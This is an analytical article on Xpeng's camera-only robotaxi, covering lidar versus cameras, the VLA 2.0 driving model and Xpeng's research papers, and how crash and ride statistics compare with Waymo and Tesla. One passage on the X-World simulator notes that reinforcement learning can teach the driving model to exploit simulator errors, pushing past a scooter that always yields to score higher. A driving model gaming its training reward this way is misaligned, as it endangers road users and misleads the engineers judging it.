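Xpeng used to favour lidar. The G9, the car it first tested on Guangzhou's roads in 2022, had 31 sensors including two lidars, which were meant to reduce blind spots, according to *An Elevated Experience* (Shapiro, 2021). In May 2026 He Xiaopeng said that lidar was a good thing but that cars no longer needed it. The following month, responding to rumours about China's new safety standard, an Xpeng vice-president said it was false that Level 4 cars must have lidar, according to *小鹏回应网传“L3 必须双冗余、L4 必须加激光雷达”* (IT之家, 2026). Even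 if the rules allow a car without lidar, its maker still has to show that the cameras are good enough.

The commercial argument for cameras is that they cost less. Chen argues that an ordinary production car at Level 4 would undercut Waymo and the older Chinese companies, whose converted cars are also slow to build. But this argument is weaker against newer lidar cars, which are becoming cheaper too. Pony.ai said in April 2025 that its seventh-generation system had cut hardware costs by 70 percent, according to China Daily's *Pony.ai debuts new robotaxi system at Auto Shanghai* (2025). It designed the system to last 600,000 kilometres, so every 10,000 yuan of extra sensors adds less than 0.02 yuan per kilometre over that distance.

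Lidar's main technical advantage is that it measures distance directly, by timing a laser pulse to an object and back. The round trip takes about a third of a microsecond for an object 50 metres away. A camera records only brightness and colour, so software has to work out the distance from clues such as the object's apparent size.

Estimating distance from a camera image becomes harder the farther away a person is. With a typical lens, a person 1.7 metres tall might fill 68 pixels of the image at 50 metres and 34 at 100 metres. An error of one pixel then shifts the estimated distance by about 0.7 metres at 50 metres and three metres at 100 metres. If the software mistakes a child 1.2 metres tall for an adult, it places the child at 71 metres instead of 50.

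Supporters of cameras can reply that no modern system relies on an object's size alone to estimate distance. The software also compares successive images, uses the position of a pedestrian's feet on the road and has learned from a vast amount of driving. The car doesn't need centimetre accuracy at 100 metres, as long as its estimate improves in time to brake. These arguments are good for ordinary traffic but weaker for objects the software has rarely encountered, such as a mattress or an overturned trailer. Lidar can detect a solid obstacle before software has identified it, although it may struggle with dark or very small objects, and software still has to determine whether to brake for a plastic bag.

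Lidar has an advantage in the dark because it supplies its own light. Cameras depend on street lamps and headlights, and Xpeng says its driving software works with the GX's adaptive high beam. Xpeng also presented the GX in a rainstorm at night, but the headlights and a display on the windscreen were helping a human driver, so the demonstration doesn't show what the cameras could have handled by themselves.

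Rain and fog cause problems for both cameras and lidar. Drops on a lens blur the image, while drops in the air scatter laser pulses and can produce false echoes. Low sun is more of a problem for cameras and can dazzle several at once if they face the same way, though a lidar may still detect the car ahead.

Glare, like water in a connector, can make several parts fail at once. Xpeng gave the GX two different kinds of brake so that one fault would not disable both, and the same reasoning favours a second kind of sensor. A camera-only system can slow down or stop when visibility is poor, provided it detects the problem in time. Two kinds of sensor sometimes give conflicting readings, and the software may rely on the wrong one. Engineers can work on that problem, but adding cameras won't help much if the sun dazzles them all.

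Maps are a separate choice from lidar. A good map shows the car a hidden junction or a confusing lane before it gets there. But the company first has to survey the streets, and roadworks can make the map wrong overnight. A car that doesn't need a detailed map is easier to move to a new city, which matters to Xpeng because it wants to sell robotaxis abroad. Chen reports that Xpeng has tested its driver assistance in Germany, the Netherlands and France since July and offered public rides in Paris in November. This is some evidence that the software can cope with unfamiliar roads, but only at Level 2.

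Xpeng has not published a measured comparison of its cameras with lidar. It could make one without redesigning the car by mounting a lidar on some test robotaxis only to record data. After several months of driving at night, in heavy rain and into low sun, engineers could count the objects in the car's path that the lidar detected and the cameras missed or misplaced. They would have to check the lidar's detections against the video to rule out false alarms. An outside laboratory should choose the routes and publish the misses, especially those in which the car would not have had time to stop.

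## The driving model: from camera images to steering

Xpeng's robotaxi runs on VLA 2.0, the company's second-generation vision-language-action model. This neural network turns camera images and instructions into driving actions. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, which Xpeng sets through training. The company presented the model in November 2025, began sending it to private cars in March 2026 and announced its first major upgrade in August. Xpeng has not said which version the robotaxi uses.

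Xpeng has not published a full description of the model in its cars. In 2026, its researchers released several papers on experimental versions. These papers explain how such a system works, but the model running in Guangzhou may differ from the versions they describe.

### From camera images to a path

*X-Foresight* (Li, Qian, Guo et al., 2026) gives the fullest account of the process. Suppose a robotaxi is driving down a street at 50 km/h and a delivery rider on a scooter is about to pull out around a parked van.

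1. The cameras film the street. The cars that recorded Xpeng's research data have seven: two facing forwards, four at the sides and one at the rear. The robotaxi may have a different set.
2. An image encoder divides each picture into small squares and converts them into tokens. A token is a list of numbers that represents a piece of the input, in this case a patch of the street. The scooter might fill only a few.
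3. The software adds tokens for the route instruction and the car's recent movements. It also adds empty "query" tokens, which mark the places for the network's predictions.
4. The network compares the tokens with one another, across cameras and over time. This links the scooter to its position a moment earlier and to the van beside it.
5. The network produces the car's next movements. In *X-Mind* by Zhao, Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), another Xpeng paper, these are two numbers: how hard to accelerate or brake, and how fast to turn.
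6. Control software converts the movements into commands for the motors, steering and brakes.

The August upgrade added a memory of the previous 30 seconds, according to 凤凰网科技's *小鹏汽车宣布进入主驾无人关键道路验证阶段，第二代VLA实现L2至L4能力贯通* (2026). That would help if a scooter disappeared behind a van for a while. The new version also predicts what nearby road users may do over the next six seconds.

It then generates several possible paths with flow matching, a method that turns random numbers step by step into a plausible path. Different random numbers lead to different paths, such as braking behind the scooter or moving left around it. Xpeng used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring its attempts, to make the system choose the more human-like path. That should make the ride feel natural, but the most human-like path is not always the safest.

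### What Xpeng removed

Some earlier driving models turned the images into a description in words, such as "scooter pulling out ahead, slow down", and then turned that description into an action. Xpeng said in November 2025 that VLA 2.0 had eliminated this "language translation" step, according to Carsifu's *Xpeng unveils new tech for AI, robotaxis, humanoid robots, flying cars*. The new model goes straight from images to actions.

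Speed is a good reason for the change. The technology site Leikeji reports that one of Xpeng's Turing chips can run a language model at just over 20 tokens per second. A 20-token description would therefore take almost a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 14 metres. Words also lose detail that the steering needs, such as whether a scooter described as "close on the right" is 40 centimetres away or 90.

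Language is still one of the inputs. Xpeng trains VLA 2.0 on video, human commands and the car's movements together, according to a company statement of 3 June 2026. The experimental network in *X-Foresight* also receives its navigation goal as text.

Without the middle step, engineers have no written explanation to read after a mistake. This loss is smaller than it seems, because a language model's explanation can be sensible yet have little to do with what caused the action.

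### One network or separate modules

A conventional self-driving system divides the work among separate programs. A perception module finds and labels the objects around the car, a prediction module estimates where they will go, and a planning module chooses a path. Longport's *Pushing the second generation VLA, XPeng bets on both mass-produced cars* contrasts these steps with VLA 2.0, which maps images directly to actions.

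The weakness of separate modules is that each depends on a simplified description from the one before. If the perception module labels the scooter rider a pedestrian, the prediction module will use a walking speed, and the planning module may leave too small a gap. A single network passes on much more of the original information. It could respond to the angle of the scooter's front wheel even if no engineer had thought to include wheel angles in the description.

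Modules are easier to test, however. *X-World* (Zheng, Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers can measure separately how well a modular system detects objects, tracks them and forecasts their movements. They usually have to judge a single network by how the whole car drives. After a crash, a modular system's records might show that it had mislabeled the scooter. With a single network, engineers would have to repeat the scene with small changes to find out what it had responded to.

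Xpeng's researchers recover some of this information by training the network to produce more than a path. In *X-Foresight*, it also learns to draw the surroundings from above. If the scooter is missing from the drawing, the network may have failed to detect it, but a correct drawing doesn't prove that the network used what it drew to choose the path.

### The 80-millisecond response

Xpeng says its driving system responds within 80 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, the robotaxi travels about 1.1 metres in that time. An alert person usually needs about a second to react to something unexpected, during which the car would travel roughly 14 metres. The software has this advantage only if it recognises the danger.

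The 80 milliseconds may not include the wait for the next image. The cameras behind Xpeng's research data recorded 12 images per second, or one every 83 milliseconds. If the scooter moved just after one image, the network could not detect the movement until the next, and the car would travel about 2.3 metres before the system responded. By Xpeng's figures, the brakes need up to another 150 milliseconds, which brings the distance to as much as about 4.4 metres. Xpeng could clarify this by stating when it starts timing and how many images per second the robotaxi's cameras supply.

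The August upgrade raised response speed by 300 percent, according to 凤凰网科技's *小鹏第二代VLA迎首次重大升级* (2026), but the report gives no times in milliseconds. Taken literally, the new version responds in a quarter of the old time. If 80 milliseconds was the old response time, the new one would be 20 milliseconds. If 80 milliseconds is the new time, the old version took 320 milliseconds, during which the car would travel 4.4 metres.

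### Learning from recorded driving

Xpeng trains VLA 2.0 mainly on recordings of people driving. The network receives the images up to a given moment and predicts what the driver did next. A training program compares the prediction with the recording and adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this a huge number of times.

The company and its researchers have given several measures of the scale. Liu Xianming, who heads Xpeng's General Intelligence Center, supplied the March figures.

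| Date | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 50 petabytes of training data and 468 model iterations since the 2025 Tech Day | Longport |
| May 2026 | 280,000 hours of driving in 34 million clips, or 13.8 trillion tokens | *X-Foresight* |
| June 2026 | Hundreds of millions of clips, and over four trillion tokens per iteration | XPENG |
| August 2026 | In-car model larger by a factor of 3.5 | 凤凰网科技 |

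The May figures describe a research dataset, so they needn't match the others. Its 280,000 hours equal 32 years of continuous driving, but most driving is uneventful. In the data for *X-World*, the car was driving normally 74.8 percent of the time and standing still another 21 percent. Everything else, including hard braking, made up about 4 percent.

*X-Foresight* deals with this by training more often on moments when the car changed speed or direction sharply. The program scores each moment as

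λₓ|aₓ| + λᵧ|aᵧ|,

where aₓ is the acceleration or braking along the road, aᵧ is the sideways acceleration, and the two λs set how much each counts. It adds the highest scores from three short periods around the moment, so that the approach to a manoeuvre and its aftermath also count.

This is a sensible way to find emergencies, but it finds only those the driver reacted to. If a child nearly ran into the road and the driver didn't notice, the car's acceleration would show nothing unusual.

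### Predicting before acting

A network can learn to copy drivers without learning much about how traffic moves. *X-Foresight* therefore trains it to predict future camera images as well as actions. Li and colleagues compared this version with an ordinary VLA model trained at the same scale, on 1,024 processors. The new version had predicted collisions in 0.191 percent of test moments, compared with 0.228 percent for the ordinary model, and the average sideways error of its path was 15.7 centimetres instead of 16.8.

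This is good evidence that prediction helps. But the tests used Xpeng's own recorded data, and the collision figure is a share of the moments evaluated, so nobody can convert it into crashes per kilometre.

*X-Mind* aims to reduce the computation needed for prediction. Its network first produces a simple sketch of the next few seconds, seen from above, with lanes, vehicles, traffic lights, the route and the speed limit. It then chooses a path to fit the sketch. The sketch needs 96 tokens for twelve future frames, whereas using detailed image features added 3,584 and made the calculation take 22 times as long as the basic model. If the basic model took 80 milliseconds, the longer calculation would take almost 1.8 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 24 metres. The sketch added a tenth to the calculation time and gave more accurate paths.

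Zhao and colleagues ran these experiments on one eighth of the research dataset. They present *X-Mind* as practical for cars, but their results come from recorded driving and don't show that the robotaxi uses it.

The evidence that *X-Foresight* has reached cars is stronger, although Xpeng's statements conflict on when it did. The company said in June that it had fully integrated *X-Foresight* into VLA 2.0, but the August announcement described the upgrade as the system's first use in vehicles. August is more likely, since that announcement concerned a particular release. 经济观察报's *小鹏第二代VLA大模型首次重大升级 AI从理解空间走向理解时空* (2026) identifies the release as XOS 6.3.0, which debuted in the G9L, a private car.

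新浪科技's *登顶Waymo智驾榜单，12个SOTA* (2026) reported on 29 November that a newer Xpeng model, designed for several kinds of machine, had topped a Waymo driving leaderboard. The ranking is useful for comparing the model with other research models, but it reveals little about the taxis unless Xpeng installs the same model in them.

### FastDriveVLA and the tokens that don't matter

Another way to save time is to discard parts of the image before the main network processes them. Researchers from Xpeng and Peking University developed a method for this and tested it on an existing driving model (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *FastDriveVLA*). Each 1,596-by-1,596-pixel test image produced 3,249 tokens, so one token covered a 28-by-28-pixel square. A pedestrian 68 pixels tall would be less than three tokens high.

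The method adds a small network that scores every token. To train it, the researchers divided images into foreground (people, roads, vehicles, traffic signs and barriers) and background (buildings, sky and roadside trees). A second network then had to rebuild the foreground from the high-scoring tokens and the background from the low-scoring ones. Without the background task, the scoring network could have succeeded by giving every token a high score.

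For training, Cao and colleagues made 241,000 pairs of images and foreground outlines from nuScenes, a public dataset of city driving. They tested the method on 6,019 nuScenes samples. The table shows the average results over the next one, two and three seconds of driving.

| Tokens kept | Path error | Collisions | Paths touching the road boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,249 (all) | 31.8 cm | 0.24% | 2.80% |
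| 2,436 | 31.8 cm | 0.26% | 2.77% |
| 1,624 | 32.1 cm | 0.25% | 2.94% |
| 812 | 32.6 cm | 0.29% | 2.91% |

Discarding three quarters of the tokens cut the number of calculations by a factor of 7.5 and the time needed to process the input by a factor of 3.7.

When XPENG announced the work in December 2025, it led with the 7.5-fold saving and linked the research to Level 4. That figure comes from the last row of the table, where the collision rate was highest. Cao and colleagues recommend discarding only half of the tokens. The differences in collision rates are small, and the researchers warn that such low rates are sensitive to chance. At three seconds, the rate rose from 0.60 percent (about 36 samples) to 0.70 percent (about 42).

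The test also could not show what would happen after a mistake. It was "open-loop", meaning the researchers compared each planned path with a recording and the car never followed the plan. If the model overlooked a cyclist, the next image still came from the human driver's safe route.

Separating foreground from background also carries a risk. Buildings rarely affect how people drive, but a child may run out of a doorway, and the scoring network would have to detect immediately that this part of the "background" had become important.

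Cao and colleagues used an open research model called Impromptu-VLA, so their paper doesn't establish that VLA 2.0 discards tokens in this way. According to IT之家's *小鹏汽车：第二代VLA已实现L2至L4能力贯通* (2026), Xpeng's August announcement described "learned" token compression that keeps the input information, which sounds more like combining tokens than discarding them.

### Making a smaller model for the car

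A data centre can run a larger model than a car can. Xpeng transfers a large model's abilities to smaller ones by distillation, in which a large "teacher" network processes many driving scenes and a smaller "student" learns to reproduce its output. The student can learn more from this than from the recordings alone, because a recording contains only the path the driver took, and the teacher's output may also indicate that a second path was nearly as good.

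Xpeng's clearest example is VLA 2.0 Lite, a version for private cars with less computing power. The company released it in September for cars with one Turing chip and plans to start sending it to cars with two Nvidia Orin-X chips in December, according to TechWeb's *物理AI走向完整智能体竞争，小鹏发布图灵具身智能架构* (2026). The robotaxi has four Turing chips, so it can probably run a much larger version. Xpeng has not published the size of the robotaxi's version or how much it differs from the teacher model.

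A student model may match its teacher in ordinary traffic but do worse in rare situations, and the average score may not show the difference because it mostly reflects ordinary traffic. It would be useful to test both models on the same rare and dangerous scenes and publish the cases where only the student failed.

Xpeng also says that software agents have run the training cycle since version 6.4.0, and that this makes training 10 to 12 times faster. Faster training lets engineers correct a fault sooner, but it also gives them more versions to check. In March, Liu reported 468 iterations since the previous November, or about four a day. Most were presumably experiments, but each one that reaches a robotaxi needs its own safety tests.

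### Practice in a learned simulator

A recording can't respond to the network's decisions. If the human driver went straight and the network steers left, the video still shows the car going straight. Xpeng therefore built *X-World*, a simulator trained on driving videos to predict how a scene changes. Given a proposed action and recent images from seven cameras, it generates the images the cameras would record next.

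In the scooter example, the driving model might brake gently. The simulator then generates the street as it would look from a slightly slower car, with the scooter farther out, and the driving model selects its next action. This is a closed loop because each action affects the next images. Engineers can repeat the scene at night or in rain and compare two versions of the model under the same conditions.

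Xpeng can also use the simulator to train the model by reinforcement learning, without a crash hurting anyone. The model tries different actions, a program scores the results, and training makes the higher-scoring actions more likely. Xpeng said in June that it was already using *X-World* for such training, for tests and for producing artificial data.

*X-World 1.6* (Xpeng GWM Team, 2026) describes the November version of the simulator, which can control traffic lights and road markings and turn recorded places into "virtual cities". The team doubled the training data but removed overexposed images and video from dirty or blocked lenses. That improves the generated images, but it probably leaves the simulator with few training examples of the camera failures that matter most in a car without lidar. Engineers would have to add dirt and glare to the generated images.

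Reinforcement learning can also teach the driving model to exploit errors in a simulator. If the simulated scooter always gives way, the model may learn to push past it and score higher for doing so. The GWM Team reports no road-test figures showing how often results in *X-World 1.6* match those on real streets. Xpeng could check this by recreating recorded near misses without showing the simulator how they ended.

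### VLT and the three-layer architecture

At its Tech Day on 25 November, Xpeng announced that the robotaxi would be the first of its vehicles to receive VLT, a component that interprets complex scenes, reasons and plans tasks. According to 快科技, VLA turns what the car perceives into driving actions, while VLT handles problems that take several steps.

Xpeng also presented an architecture with three layers for its cars and robots. Monika (2026), in *XPENG unveils Turing embodied intelligence architecture, advancing AI across vehicles and robots*, sets out their roles:

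- System 2 interprets goals, reasons and plans tasks.
- System 1 decides how to act in the current surroundings. VLA 2.0 belongs here.
- System 0 controls the machine in real time.

VLT's role matches that of System 2. Chen compares the layers to the brain, the cerebellum and instinct, and reports that Xpeng also calls the architecture VLA 3.0.

If police closed the street to a passenger's hotel, VLT might work out that the car can reach the back entrance from the next street. VLA would drive there around parked vans and pedestrians, and System 0 would adjust the steering and brakes. If a child ran out, VLA would have to respond by itself because the car could not wait for VLT to finish reasoning.

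This arrangement probably brings back some of the language processing that Xpeng took out of VLA. Taking a second to reason is acceptable when choosing an entrance, although it is too slow for avoiding a scooter.

Xpeng has not explained what happens when the layers' outputs conflict. VLT's plan might be to drive through a gap in the barriers while VLA treats the barriers as an obstacle. A safe design would let VLA block that plan, but the car might then stay where it was until a remote operator helped. Xpeng announced VLT as a future addition, so the November rides don't show how well it works.

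### One model for Level 2 and Level 4

Xpeng says it designed VLA 2.0 for Level 4 from the start and that one software architecture covers both Level 2 and Level 4. In August it spoke of a "unified technical base". These phrases could mean that the robotaxi and the private cars run the same network, or that Xpeng trains separate networks with the same design, data and tools. The second is a weaker claim, but sharing these would still save a lot of work.

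The main benefit of sharing is experience of rare events. Suppose a ladder falls off a lorry once in a million kilometres. A hundred robotaxis driving 300 kilometres a day would meet this about once a month. A hundred thousand private cars driving 30 kilometres a day would meet it three times a day. A private driver taking over can also show engineers where the software may have been wrong.

But data from supervised cars reflects the combined performance of the driver and the software. If the software made a dangerous mistake every 10,000 kilometres and drivers corrected 99 out of 100, the cars would crash once every million kilometres. Without the drivers, the same cars would crash once every 10,000 kilometres.

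According to company figures reported by TechWeb, the rate of insurance claims for privately owned Xpeng cars has fallen by 13.93 percent since VLA 2.0 came out, and assisted driving made up more than half of the distance driven in the first month. The drop in claims is encouraging for Level 2, but neither figure shows how often an owner prevented an accident.

Owners also choose when to use the software. Many will switch it off in a storm or at a confusing junction, so the data contains fewer of the situations where it would probably fail. When a driver takes over, the recording shows what they did next but not what the software would have done. Xpeng could continue the scene in its simulator, but the result would depend on the simulator's accuracy.

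Supervised cars also rarely have to bring themselves to a safe stop, because they can hand a difficult situation to the driver. Millions of kilometres of successful lane keeping are therefore little evidence that the robotaxi can stop itself safely.

In a nighttime example from *X-Foresight*, a car approached a red traffic light that would turn green before the car arrived. The ordinary model planned to stop, while the predictive model planned to continue, as the human driver had. Li and colleagues count this as a success, and it would make the ride smoother. If the light stays red, the driver of a private car can brake, but a robotaxi with an empty driver's seat has to detect that its prediction was wrong while it still has room to stop.

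## Judging whether the car is safe enough without a driver

To judge whether the robotaxi is safe enough, an outsider needs to know how often it makes dangerous mistakes and how far it has driven. A wrong prediction at a red light matters far more if it happens every few thousand kilometres than if it happens once in a hundred million. Xpeng has published only a number of rides, and neither of these figures.

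### More than 2,200 rides

He Xiaopeng told investors on 24 August that the robotaxi had completed more than 2,000 internal test orders in Guangzhou, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Robotaxi completes over 2,000 internal tests in Guangzhou* (2026). 快科技 reported that the total had passed 2,200 by 8 October.

The reported pace of these rides dropped oddly after August. He took the first one on 9 July, according to 凤凰网科技's *小鹏汽车Robotaxi内测第一单完成，8个月跑通全链路* (2026), so Xpeng averaged about 43 rides a day until the August announcement. Over the next 45 days it added 300 at most, or fewer than seven a day. Later reports don't explain the drop. In late October, 郑 still gave the total as more than 2,000, and IT之家 repeated the August count in its November report.

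Xpeng may have stopped updating the number. Or it may have moved cars to tests with an empty driver's seat after it received the August permit, and those tests might not count as orders. Either way, most of the published rides took place before Xpeng upgraded its driving model at the end of August. If the robotaxi received that upgrade, only 200 or 300 of the published rides tested the newer software.

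The reports on these rides do not give the distance driven, how often safety officers intervened or the number of crashes. An outside organisation tested the car on a closed site before the January permit, but the results are not public. He's statement that the rides covered the "full workflow" of a passenger service means that ordering, pick-up and drop-off worked, but it is little evidence of how well the car drove.

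For scale, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). At that rate, it completes 2,200 rides in about an hour.

### What 2,200 clean rides would prove

Suppose that all 2,200 rides passed without a serious event. Xpeng has not said that they did, but this is the best result the count allows. If the chance of a serious event on each ride is p, the chance of 2,200 clean rides in a row is (1 − p)²²⁰⁰. This falls to 5 percent when

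p ≈ 3 / 2,200 ≈ 1 / 733.

The 95 percent upper limit on the rate of serious events is one in 733 rides. If they happened more often than that, a run of this length without one would be unlikely. The rides can't rule out a lower rate. At an assumed 10 kilometres per ride, the limit is one event per 7,300 kilometres.

The true distance may be longer because taxis also drive between passengers. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars in California drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. If the same were true of Xpeng, the limit would be closer to one event per 14,000 kilometres, provided the officers also recorded events on those drives.

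Human drivers do far better than either figure. In the American cities where Waymo operates, people had a crash serious enough to report to the police once every 396,000 kilometres (4.06 per million miles), according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Waymo also publishes human rates for other types of crash. The table converts them to kilometres and shows how far a robotaxi would have to drive without such a crash before the upper limit on its crash rate matched the human rate.

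| Type of crash | Human average | Crash-free distance needed | Rides of 10 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable | One per 396,000 km | 1.19 million km | 119,000 |
| Any injury | One per 427,000 km | 1.28 million km | 128,000 |
| Airbag deployment | One per 1.0 million km | 3.0 million km | 300,000 |
| Serious injury or death | One per 7.7 million km | 23 million km | 2.3 million |

Xpeng's rides cover about 2 percent of the shortest distance in the table. A driver with the average American crash rate would have about a 95 percent chance of completing 2,200 such rides without a police-reportable crash, so a clean record would hardly distinguish the robotaxi from an average driver. Guangzhou's crash rate may be quite different, and Xpeng would need it for a proper comparison.

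At the summer's pace of 43 rides a day, 1.19 million kilometres would take about seven and a half years. A hundred robotaxis each driving 300 kilometres a day would cover that distance in 40 days, but they would need about two years to cover the 23 million kilometres in the last row. A larger fleet therefore produces evidence faster, but exposes more people to the car before that evidence is available.

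Requiring a perfect record would also be too strict. A robotaxi as safe as Waymo's would have about a 60 percent chance of at least one police-reportable crash in 1.19 million kilometres. After one crash, the distance needed to show that the car matches the human crash rate rises to about 1.9 million kilometres. Companies should be able to publish a crash and keep collecting evidence. Otherwise, they have a reason to stop counting when the results look good.

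All of these calculations are valid only if the rides are a fair sample of future driving. Xpeng's employees travelled within a limited zone, perhaps repeatedly on the same few roads. A thousand trips along one wide avenue are little evidence of how safely the car would drive on an old street full of scooters.

### Counting interventions

Xpeng did not carry passengers with the driver's seat empty until November, so a safety officer was probably at the wheel for all the published rides. If so, crashes are a poor measure of the software, because the officer's job is to prevent them.

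Suppose that officers intervened on 44 of the 2,200 rides. On most of those rides, the car was only hesitating behind a parked van, but engineers reconstructed the scenes and found two in which it would have hit something. The recorded crash count would be zero, but without an officer the car would have crashed about once every 11,000 kilometres, or 36 times as often as the average American driver.

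The raw number of interventions can overstate the car's mistakes if a nervous officer brakes early when the car didn't need help. It can also understate them if an officer trusts the car too much, or if another road user swerves and prevents a crash. Xpeng would therefore have to publish the instructions it gives its officers as well as the count.

In November 2025, He Xiaopeng said that Xpeng's system had completed a 49-minute test route with one human intervention, while Tesla's Full Self-Driving had needed seven (Ticong, 2025, *Chinese EV Maker XPENG Unveils Robotaxis, Robots, and Flying Cars*). That figure is now out of date, because the test took place before Xpeng had built its production robotaxi and long before the August upgrade.

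It was also a single run of an internal test. One intervention in 49 minutes is compatible with a true average of anywhere from one every nine minutes to one every 32 hours. A rate of one every 49 minutes would mean about 12 interventions in a ten-hour taxi shift, which is respectable for driver assistance but far too many for a car with nobody at the wheel.

### Simulation, test tracks and the safety case

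A company has to decide whether to remove the driver before it has millions of kilometres of driverless driving to judge from, so it has to rely largely on other evidence. One scene that every robotaxi will eventually meet is a road that workers have partly closed with cones at night.

A simulator like Xpeng's can vary this scene thousands of times, which makes it the best way to find mistakes that depend on a rare combination of circumstances. But it can't reveal mistakes that depend on something missing from the simulation. If simulated cones are always clean and upright, for example, a good score is weak evidence that the car will handle a dirty cone lying on its side.

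Tests on a closed track use real cones, headlights and brakes. Testers can roll a dummy into the road or disconnect a steering motor at a chosen moment, which would be reckless in traffic. But they can stage only a few hundred scenes, and the engineers may know the scenes in advance. A car can pass every test and still fail at a kind of junction that the testers didn't include.

A safety case is a written argument that brings these results together. Waymo describes its own as a formal explanation of how a developer determines that its system is safe enough for public roads without a human driver. The document has to connect each claim with evidence. For a claim that the car recognises closed lanes, for example, a reviewer can check whether the developer tested this in heavy rain.

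A safety case depends on its assumptions, and its author usually wants to launch the car, so outside review is valuable. A current example from the United States concerns the vehicle more than its driving software. On 3 September 2026, the day Tesla put its Cybercab into commercial service, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, opened an audit of how Tesla had certified the car. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will consider something the certificate alone would not have revealed, which is how far Tesla relied on deciding that certain safety standards did not apply to a car without pedals or a steering wheel.

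### Which human driver to compare with

Crash rates from real streets cover situations that nobody thought to simulate or stage. However, the data come late, and the car's relative safety depends on which human drivers it is compared with. The average for all drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. A car that beat that average would make the streets safer, but many passengers would expect it to be at least as safe as a sober taxi driver.

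Before releasing new software, Waymo compares the car's ability to avoid collisions with that of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard. It compares crash rates with the average for all drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive while alert. From July 2027, China's national safety standard will require the alert driver's level of performance, so Xpeng could match the average crash rate and still not meet the standard.

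Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, thinks human drivers are a reasonable starting benchmark but that services will need to be "magnitudes safer" as they expand (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). That seems right as a prediction about public trust. But requiring that level of safety before a small trial starts would mean requiring evidence that only a large service can produce.

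### Waymo's record

Waymo has by far the strongest published evidence. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company takes its own crash data from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and compares them with crash rates for human drivers, drawn from police records in the same areas. It weights the human rates towards the districts where its taxis drive most, and adjusts the human injury rate for unreported crashes.

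On this basis, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They had 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, about three compared with an expected 58 for human drivers. The smallest improvement was in rear-end crashes, with 88 causing injuries compared with an expected 169. The figures count crashes regardless of fault, and a robotaxi has limited ability to prevent another driver from hitting it from behind.

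An independent study with a stricter sample reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers removed duplicates and incidents in which the automation was off, then judged which of the remaining 736 crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Twenty-two percent qualified. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68 percent fewer than human drivers over the same distance.

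The results by city depend heavily on the method. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35 percent fewer police-reportable crashes than among human drivers, while Waymo calculates 90 percent fewer injury crashes. The two count different crashes over different periods. With Waymo's weighting, the human injury rate is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, and a higher human rate makes the robotaxi look better. In Austin, IIHS found 4 percent more crashes than among human drivers, but the sample was small.

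The total number of crashes can be a misleading measure of safety. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but crashes per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor.

Some objections to Waymo's figures are harder to answer. The company can't adjust for the time of day, because the records of human mileage are annual averages. None of its cities gets much snow. Reimer adds that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, which means that many of the miles were driven by versions that no longer carry passengers.

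The most serious recent problem was how Waymo's driverless cars handled roadworks and police, though it involved no crash. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, one tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways and called them an "imminent hazard", Sataua reports. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction, and the company's corrections had not solved the problem.

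These events caused no injuries or collisions, so a crash rate would not have included them. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways. The cars could therefore have an excellent record on city streets despite a dangerous fault elsewhere. Xpeng would need to count such near misses if it extends its rides to faster roads.

### Tesla's record

Tesla is the closer technical comparison, because its robotaxis also drive without lidar. In July 2026 the company said its cars had driven 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*).

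That depends on what counts as "notable". *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted about three driverless crashes a month in NHTSA's reports from May to July. Even if none had been serious enough to report to the police, the upper limit from 380,000 miles would be 7.9 police-reportable crashes per million miles, almost twice the human rate.

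Motorhead counted 24 driverless Tesla crashes in nearly 2 million miles by the end of September, or about 12 per million. Comparing this with the human rate of 4.06 would be unfair because companies also report bumps that drivers wouldn't report to the police. If only 22 percent of these crashes were comparable, the share IIHS found for earlier years, Tesla's rate would be about 2.6. The right figure is probably between 2.6 and 12, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of the most minor incidents in 2025. The newsletter's headline is stronger than this count supports.

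Motorhead also argues that robotaxi crashes are rising faster than the distance driven. But if the July and September distances are both right, there were at least 16 crashes per million miles before Tesla's July statement and at most 11 afterwards. The fall may be due to chance, because there were so few crashes.

*Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) says that the Cybercab, Tesla's car without a steering wheel, had eight reported crashes in its first two months of service. Four involved driverless cars, and the other four involved versions with controls and a human supervisor. One crash in Austin at 8 km/h led to hospital treatment, so low-speed crashes can still cause harm. But Tesla's reports also include a car that another driver hit from behind, which has nothing to do with the choice between cameras and lidar. The distance driven by Cybercabs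 alone isn't available, so a crash rate can't be calculated from the eight crashes.

A useful record also has to show who was driving. Motorhead found that a remote operator was steering in five Tesla robotaxi crashes, and that Tesla's reports on two of them did not list the remote operator in the driver field.

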